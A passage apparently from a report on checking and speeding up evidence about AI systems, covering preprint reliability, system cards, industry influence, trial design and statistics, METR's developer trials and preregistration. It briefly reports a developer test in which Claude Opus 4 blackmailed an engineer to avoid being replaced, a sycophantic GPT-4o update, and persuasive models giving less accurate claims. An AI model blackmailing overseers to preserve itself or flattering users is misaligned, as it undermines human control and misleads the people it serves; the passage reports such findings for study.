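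The ban targets authors who did not read their own papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives examples of the evidence moderators look for, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. Someone who invents data but proofreads carefully would leave no such evidence. One offence is enough for a ban, though a section chair must confirm it and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. After the one-year ban, the author must get papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them.

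Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, attributed the monthly limit to a few authors who were submitting many poor papers. Gault reports that moderators spent so long on these that good papers could wait days or weeks. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

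Avasthi (2026) objects that the monthly limit on new papers makes the pace of science depend on how many hours volunteers can spare, just as AI tools let people get from a question to a result in days. This could hurt a small team that tests every new model. But the limit doesn't cover new versions of existing papers, so the team could add each model's results to a paper it has already posted.

### How much preprints change in peer review

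The best evidence on how much preprints change before journal publication comes from medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors and governments had to rely on them. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared about 180 biomedical preprints with the versions that journals later published. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes were matters of degree and left the basic conclusion intact.

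All the papers in that sample had gone from preprint to journal by the end of April 2020, so some reviewers must have worked very fast. Slower reviewers might have demanded more changes. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022) used a two-year window in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles*. Among preprints posted in September 2020 on medRxiv, a repository for medicine, they found 547 clinical studies that journals had since published. The preprint and journal versions had matching interpretations in 96.2% of the studies they could compare, and matching results in 81.1%.

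Bero, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) compared the preprint and journal versions of 67 COVID-19 studies in finer detail, and found discrepancies in the results of all but 23. Some journal versions included outcomes that the preprint had left out, and others gave different numbers for the same outcome. Together, the studies suggest that peer review often changes a medical paper's numbers but seldom changes its main message.

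These comparisons leave out preprints that never reached a journal. Zeraatkar, Pitre and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency of covid-19 trial preprints with published reports and impact for decision making*, found that half of the trial preprints were still unpublished after six months and a third after a year. Some of the unpublished preprints may have had errors that reviewers caught. A preprint that matches its journal version can also be wrong, because reviewers can miss the authors' mistakes.

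AI preprints may be less reliable than medical ones for several reasons. medRxiv asks for details of ethics approval and trial registration, which arXiv does not require. Clinical researchers share fairly settled ways of measuring whether a patient died or left hospital, while AI safety researchers often invent their own tests for behaviour such as deception. The COVID-19 studies cover papers from 2020 and 2021, before authors could use a chatbot to write a plausible paper quickly.

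### How long corrections take

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which soon became prominent in debates about AI and science. The paper described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

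Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the research and alerted the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the author to request a withdrawal, but he had not done so, so it asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. arXiv's administrators withdrew it on 20 May, five months after its recorded submission date.

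Peer review might not have prevented this. The paper was already with the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but referees usually see an author's tables and methods and have no independent way to confirm that a company ran the experiment. MIT has not said what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws. Toner-Rodgers described random assignment, which normally makes a study more credible and may be part of why people trusted the paper.

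Readers can correct a paper much faster when they can see its data. On 15 June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues posted *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had answered every question in a test set from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science.

Two days later three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, published a rebuttal based on data and code that the team had put online. They found that about 4% of the questions were unanswerable, for example because they referred to missing material, so a perfect score should have been impossible. The team had used GPT-4 to grade the answers against the official solutions, and if GPT-4 marked an answer wrong, the program tried other prompts until an answer passed. Some prompts also included worked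 examples nearly identical to the question.

The researchers withdrew the preprint before the end of the month. In their notice, they said that they had lacked permission to release the data, but they did not mention the students' criticisms. A reader who saw only the notice could have concluded that the result was sound.

Rebuttals can also be wrong. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that AI models built to reason step by step failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Within a week, Alex Lawsen posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with Anthropic's Claude. It correctly pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. But it also contained mathematical errors, and Lawsen later explained that he had meant it as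 a joke. The models had also failed on some solvable puzzles, so the valid objection removed only part of Apple's evidence.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

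Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the mistakes found within a day. A better reason for confidence is that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it and from accepted mathematics. If a sign error makes a step invalid, Lean rejects the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the problem they wanted solved, but that takes much less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

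Safety researchers have no equivalent software for verifying their findings. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of conversations. Software can recalculate the percentage from the graded replies, but it can't prove that the test prompts resemble what patients ask or that the grader recognised dangerous advice. Checking those things requires evidence from real users and judgements by doctors, and both can be wrong.

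Readers of the mathematics papers could also estimate how often the model made progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, which puts the rate at roughly one in eleven. With safety papers, readers often do not know how many tests the researchers ran and left out.

### System cards and laboratory reports

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day they release the model, so it is often the first detailed safety evidence that outsiders get.

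Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its system card on 22 May 2025. The card describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. The card also discloses that Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

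Outsiders could hardly have produced these results by release day without the developer's help. The card also shows that developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few options, so the 84% does not estimate how often Claude behaves this way in ordinary use.

A system card covers only the tests that the developer chose to run. For example, OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so it had no result to report. Cards can also describe an early version of a model that differs from the released version.

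Developers have also decided whether and when to publish a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first card, a short one, about three weeks later. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, most of which they still design themselves.

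### How companies influence research on their products

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that a company can distort the evidence about its products without faking anything. It can keep unwelcome findings private, publish favourable ones, design studies that are unlikely to detect harm, and fund academics who already share its views. Most of their examples involve social media companies, especially Meta.

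In one example, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook benefited its users' well-being. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. When Meta and outside academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they used a stricter standard that adjusted for the number of tests. Leaving the platform was followed by a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the adjustment and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The same result would have counted as an effect under the standard used for benefits.

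The contrast shows how a company could make benefits easier to find than harms while reporting every number accurately. It does not prove that anyone chose the standards to suit Meta, and adjusting for many tests is good practice.

Short studies can also miss harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many experiments ask people to give up social media for a few weeks, although harms such as depression may build up over years. Chatbot developers could make the same mistake by testing only single replies.

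Readers also cannot easily tell from a published success how many failures came before it. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and think it unlikely that the company succeeded on its first attempt. Hate speech was also declining on other platforms at the time, so the bans may not have caused the fall. A system card that describes one successful safeguard leaves readers with the same doubts about earlier failures and about whether the safeguard caused the improvement.

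The best measurements of industry influence come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference, so a reviewer who sees only the finished paper may be unlikely to spot the problem.

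The evidence on AI companies is thinner and consists mostly of single cases. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintains that she resigned. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. These cases show that AI companies control what their researchers publish, but they do not show how much this has skewed the evidence on safety.

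Developers still have good reasons to publish their own reports. Peer review would take months, and outside reviewers often could not repeat the tests because they lack access to unreleased versions and internal records. Some details, such as the prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon, would be dangerous to publish. No outsider could have written OpenAI's detailed account of the GPT-4o update, which came out four days after the company began rolling the update back.

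These are strong arguments for publishing quickly and keeping some details confidential, but much weaker ones for letting the developer alone decide which tests to run and which results to report, because an outside examiner can agree to keep secrets.

### Open code, posted reviews and outside replication

Researchers can make a preprint easier to check by posting their code, prompts, grading rules, model version and test dates. They should also post the model's replies, which other people can grade again after the developer has withdrawn the model. The MIT students could write their rebuttal in two days because they had such material. However, developers may train later models on the published prompts, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the scores without making the models safer. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping some prompts private and sharing them only with people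 who want to check the results. They can deal with selective reporting by registering their plans in advance.

Specialists can also review a paper after it goes online and publish their criticisms. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference, already posts its reviews on the public website OpenReview. A similar approach works for developers' reports. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version with fewer redactions. In its published assessment, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. Reviews like this don't have to delay the original report. However, readers can rely only on the developer's account until the review appears, and the developer decides whom to invite to review it.

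Replication is the most demanding check because another team has to rerun the test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic's team found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than it expected. A competitor has little reason to hide a rival's faults but may have reason to exaggerate them, so it helps if both companies publish their methods.

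By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. A team that repeats a test should therefore run it on the original version, if it is still available, to check whether the first team's result was reliable, and on the newest version to see whether the result still applies.

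## Rapid-cycle trials

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, no ordinary users took part. Tests like these can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether people follow it. Finding that out usually requires a randomised trial. Researchers design rapid-cycle trials to give results in days to months instead of the usual year or two, and repeat or adapt them as the product changes. Technology companies run the fastest ones on their own users. Medical researchers have developed other designs, in which they check the data at planned points or test several treatments under one protocol.

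### Product A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, then compares what the two groups do. Software usually assigns people by running each account number through a scrambling function, so a person gets the same version on every visit. The company already logs clicks, ratings and return visits, so it can get a result within days without recruiting anyone.

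It can also include far more people than a university could. A test on 1% of ChatGPT's users in spring 2025 would have covered five million people a week, while the Oxford trial of health advice had 1,298 participants in total.

A quick A/B test measures only what the company logs, which is how the flattering GPT-4o update could do well in its test. To measure harm, a company would have to take a random sample of conversations from each group and have them scored by doctors or by a grading program whose scores doctors had checked. That might add a week or two. Outsiders can't run such a test without the company's help.

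### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms get harmful advice, and a developer believes its new model has cut this to 7%. By convention, researchers checking this accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (a false positive). They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power.

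The number of people needed in each arm, meaning each group in the trial, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful advice. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.07, the first term is 7.84, the sum in the square brackets is 0.1551 and the squared difference is 0.0009. The trial therefore needs about 1,350 people per arm, or 2,700 in all.

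| Harmful advice, old model | Harmful advice, new model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | 7% | about 1,350 |
| 10% | 8.5% | about 5,850 |
| 1% | 0.7% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | about 148,000 |

Halving the difference the trial must detect, from 3 points to 1.5, makes the trial more than four times as large, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Successive versions of a model may differ only slightly, so a trial that compares them often needs more people than one that compares a chatbot with no chatbot. Researchers can sometimes use fewer participants if they score the advice on a scale instead of as harmful or not, or if each participant works under both conditions.

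### Looking at the data early

A team in a hurry will want to look at the results before everyone has taken part, and to stop if the answer already seems clear. If it uses the ordinary 5% threshold each time, it will stop too often for differences that are due to chance. The false-positive rate is 5% with one look at the data, about 8% with two equally spaced looks, and about 14% with five. Five separate experiments would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data.

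A stopping rule corrects this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. Two common rules have the names of the statisticians who proposed them in the 1970s. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop at first and gets easier later on. For five looks, the trial can stop if the p-value is below these thresholds:

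| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| False positives over the whole trial | 14% | 5% | 5% |

In exchange, a trial that runs to the end needs more people. To keep 80% power in the example above, a team using Pocock's rule would need to plan for about 1,660 people per arm instead of 1,350. With the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the team would need only about 1,390 per arm, but the trial would rarely stop at the first or second look.

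Both rules assume the team fixed the number of looks in advance. A later method, alpha spending, specifies only how much of the 5% the team may have used by the time it has collected a given share of the data. The team can then look when it needs to, for instance if a developer announces it will withdraw the model next week.

Some companies watch their A/B tests continuously and need a different method. The analyst keeps a running score that starts at 1 and can never fall below zero. If the versions are equally good, the score has no tendency to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. The analyst can therefore stop the test when the score reaches 20 and conclude that the versions differ, with a false-positive rate of no more than 5%.

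No stopping rule prevents trials that stop early for a benefit from exaggerating it. At the first of five looks under Pocock's rule, with about 330 people per arm, the trial could stop only if the observed difference was about five points or more. If the true difference is three points, every trial that stops for a benefit at that look will overstate it. A second trial, or continued use of the same arms, would normally give a smaller figure.

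### RECOVERY and the platform design

RECOVERY, the University of Oxford's COVID-19 treatment trial, is probably the best model of speed in medicine. It is a platform trial, which means researchers can add and drop treatments under a single protocol instead of starting a new trial for each. The team drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later.

The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned Covid-19 patients in British hospitals to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for other illnesses for decades. On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the first patient joined, the team announced that dexamethasone saved lives. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reports the final results. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients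 on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care alone. The dexamethasone patients were, by chance, about a year older on average. After adjustment for age, their death rate was 17% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 25% lower. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials.

| Patient's condition on joining | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
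|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients. Among patients who needed no help with breathing, more died with the drug than without it, though chance could explain that difference. A smaller trial would have had trouble detecting that the drug's effect differed between these groups.

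The trial was fast partly because it required little work from hospitals. Staff filled in short online forms, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which the team checked partly through national health records. The team also did not set the sample size before the trial started, because nobody knew how many patients would die or how many would join. It later calculated that 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give 90% power to detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 16%, at a strict 1% significance level. It stopped recruiting for the dexamethasone arm on 8 June, once it had enough patients.

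An independent committee reviewed the data as it came in, while the researchers remained unaware of the results. On 5 June the team closed the arm testing hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had attracted enormous public interest, because the drug did not reduce deaths, and kept the other arms running.

### Model versions as arms

A team could run a platform trial of chatbots in which each arm is a model version. The protocol would specify who takes part, which problems they bring, how the team scores their decisions and when an arm closes. The team would add an arm when a developer releases a new version, and close the arm but keep its data when the developer withdraws that version. At the start, an ethics committee could approve the rule for adding versions, so that the team would not need to apply again for each new model.

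The arms can also share a control group. Testing four models in four separate trials would take eight groups of 1,350 people, or 10,800 people. Sharing one control group reduces this to five groups, or 6,750 people. The total falls to about 6,080 if the control group is twice the size of each other group, since its members count in all four comparisons. RECOVERY's control group was about twice as large as its dexamethasone group for the same reason.

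A team that recruited 3,000 people a week and divided them equally among five groups would fill every group in just over two weeks. That is shorter than the average 19-day gap between flagship releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so the team could, in principle, report on each model while people were still switching to it.

Researchers should compare a new arm only with control participants who joined during the same weeks, because people get better at using chatbots and those who volunteer in September may differ from those who volunteered in March. "Usual care" also changes. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group that uses an ordinary search engine is no longer free of AI.

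Each additional arm also adds a chance of a false positive. If four models are no better than the control and the team tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to about 19%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by four, which raises the number needed per arm from 1,350 to about 1,920. Statisticians disagree about whether this correction is necessary when each arm answers a separate question, but it seems hard to avoid when a developer could pick the one good result out of four and advertise it.

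### Nineteen models in one set of experiments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has come closest to this on a large scale. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes three experiments on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

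Hackenburg and colleagues varied several factors at once, including the model a person talked to, its instructions, any further training by its developer or the researchers after its initial training, and whether it had information about the person. Extra training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, typically less than one percentage point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

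The most persuasive models made many factual claims but were less accurate, which a trial that measured only persuasion would have missed. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The experiments also included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one shifted opinions by over three points more, about the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A test of "GPT-4o" in 2024 would therefore have given a poor estimate for the product with the same name in 2025. But the team also measured the effect of features such as training and instructions, so people can use the results to roughly predict the effect of a model that did not exist at the time, which is harder with a trial of one or two products.

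The team posted its preprint in July 2025, less than four months after OpenAI released the newer GPT-4o. *Science* published the paper in December, after GPT-5 had replaced both versions. The study could not establish how much persuasion happens outside an experiment, because participants were paid to hold a political conversation that most people would not start, and they reported opinions rather than votes. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

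### METR's trials with software developers

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has seen how trials of AI tools are affected when the tools become popular. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. Willison described the design when METR published the results that July. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

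The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The finding surprised both the researchers and the developers, according to Fortune.

Each developer worked on some tasks with AI and some without, so METR was comparing people mostly with themselves and could detect a difference with few participants. But 16 developers working on large projects they knew very well are a narrow sample, and the result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may be more durable, and it is a reason to be cautious about any practitioner's report of how much time AI saves.

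METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust it. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates, in which a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
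|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the tools had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both of the later intervals are also consistent with no effect. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

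Random assignment does not correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit, because they choose before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the others. The average saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will correctly measure a 5% saving on those tasks but greatly understate the saving across all ten.

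Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would have made working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the people it most needed.

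METR considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its own data only very weak evidence of how much. It published the data, so others could try to produce a better estimate. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, calculated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour. A rough adjustment for the tasks and people missing from the data gave about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, so the 20% is better read as showing how much the missing data could matter than as an estimate of the time saved.

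### How METR changed its methods

METR listed six ways forward. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay more, so that fewer people refuse. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but make the work less realistic. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent people from picking tasks to suit the trial but would deter even more people and require a larger sample. The other three options, which don't require a human trial, are to study records of real work, ask better survey questions, and test what AI agents can do alone.

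From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR thinks that speed overstates the benefit because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as making an attractive display of unimportant data.

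The survey was cheap and broad, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. That trial also made METR more sceptical of developers' evidence. That May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research and gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because earlier work had shown how inaccurately people answer such questions.

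The question had become more important by then, because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other risk arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal records and interviews instead of a trial. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. Over 11 weeks, METR's team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on which benchmarks the team used and how it used them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

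Without random assignment, the cause of Anthropic's acceleration remains open to dispute, and nobody can assign half the company to work without AI for a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. When he counts that computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The estimates with and without this separation partly answer different questions, since AI may have been the reason for buying the computing power.

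METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) returned to random assignment, this time to compare two model versions. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

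Nobody had to work without AI, so this design removes the main reason for refusing. It is also easy to repeat when the next model comes out. However, METR presents it as a pilot, and a single task can happen to suit one model. The design also doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. A team could estimate that benefit by running a series of trials, each comparing a model with the one before, and multiplying the results, as long as the first trial included a group without AI. But if the trials are equally uncertain, the combined result of four has twice the uncertainty of a single trial on a logarithmic scale. The ratios may also change from one task to another.

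### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no experience carry out laboratory work. Governments and developers worry that AI could give untrained people dangerous skills. The researchers gave 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, access either to the internet alone or to the internet and the leading language models. The participants worked on practical biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without guidance from staff. The scorers did not know which group each participant was in.

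Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could have detected only a very large one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

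The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main comparison.

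The result still helps set an upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. They probably did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, as some people might have inferred from the models' high scores on written biology tests. The result does not show whether the same is true of later models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the researchers let participants use them. This kept participants' access close to that of real users, but it also means that the result cannot be attributed to a single version. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

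A larger pilot study would have revealed the low success rates. The researchers could also have planned to check the overall success rate partway through the trial, without separating the two groups, and to recruit more people if it was too low. Recruiting more people would have been difficult, though, because each extra participant needed eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Slow, rare and collective harms

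Fast recruitment can't shorten the time a harm such as loneliness takes to develop. Researchers can measure something that changes sooner, such as how often participants see their friends, but they need evidence that the early measure predicts the later harm. Short-term effects can even be the opposite of long-term ones. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial could suggest that smoking is good for people.

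Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to trials that take a product away and look for an improvement. Someone who stops using a language-learning app for a week will forget very little, but this doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. In a field experiment on X, switching people from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm changed their political attitudes, but switching others in the opposite direction did not. A trial that asks regular ChatGPT users to give it up for two weeks could miss a real effect for the same reason. People who have never used a chatbot would make better participants, but they are increasingly hard to find and unlike everyone else.

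Detecting rare harms takes more people than most researchers can recruit. If none of the 1,350 people in an arm comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 450. As a general rule, when there are no cases, three divided by the number of people gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Developers could recruit far more people, since the 148,000 per arm in the bottom row of the earlier table would be only 0.03% of 500 million users. For very rare and serious outcomes, health records and incident registries remain more practical than a trial.

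For some harms, such as delusions, a trial would be unethical at any sample size. In trials that an ethics committee can approve, interim analyses help protect participants because the team can require less evidence to stop an arm that seems harmful than to declare a benefit.

The speed of online experiments makes it tempting to skip consent. In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months, without users' consent, to test whether the comments changed people's minds. Some accounts had posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

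A well-run trial can still miss effects on whole groups, because standard analyses assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let American users tell their friends that they had voted. The message directly produced about 60,000 additional votes, and friends of the people who saw it cast another 280,000, so a comparison of individuals would have found less than a fifth of the total.

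They argue that the error usually makes effects look smaller than they are, because people in the control group live among people who use the product. A student without a chatbot can copy from a classmate who has one, and a voter who never talks to an AI may hear its arguments from a neighbour. The problem is probably less serious for private medical questions than for politics, schoolwork or jobs, where other people's behaviour matters more.

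Researchers can reduce it by assigning whole classes, workplaces or towns to the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have long used similar methods in their A/B tests, although academics who worked with Meta on political effects assigned individuals. Assigning groups requires a larger sample because students in one class resemble each other, so each additional student provides less new information. Researchers usually correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With classes of 30 and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. The trial that needed 1,350 people per arm would need about 3,300, or 110 classes, and every school would have to agree to take part before the trial could begin.

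## Registered reports and preregistered evaluations

A large randomised trial can still mislead if the researchers choose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots give worse medical advice to users who sound anxious. It tests three models with three wordings of the prompt, and analyses the replies with and without refusals, which gives 18 possible results. Even if anxiety makes no difference, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level could approach 60%. A paper that reported only the strongest result would be misleading even if its numbers were correct.

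Statisticians call choices like these "researcher degrees of freedom". Researchers can exploit them without meaning to, because people check a disappointing result for mistakes more carefully than a pleasing one. Preregistration and registered reports make researchers commit to their choices before they have results.

### How the two methods work

Researchers usually preregister a study by filling in a form on a repository such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. This is fairly quick, but nobody judges whether the plan is good. Binney, Smith and colleagues point out in *Practical Routes to Preregistration* that authors can keep a plan private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Few journals, if any, require reviewers to compare the finished paper with the plan.

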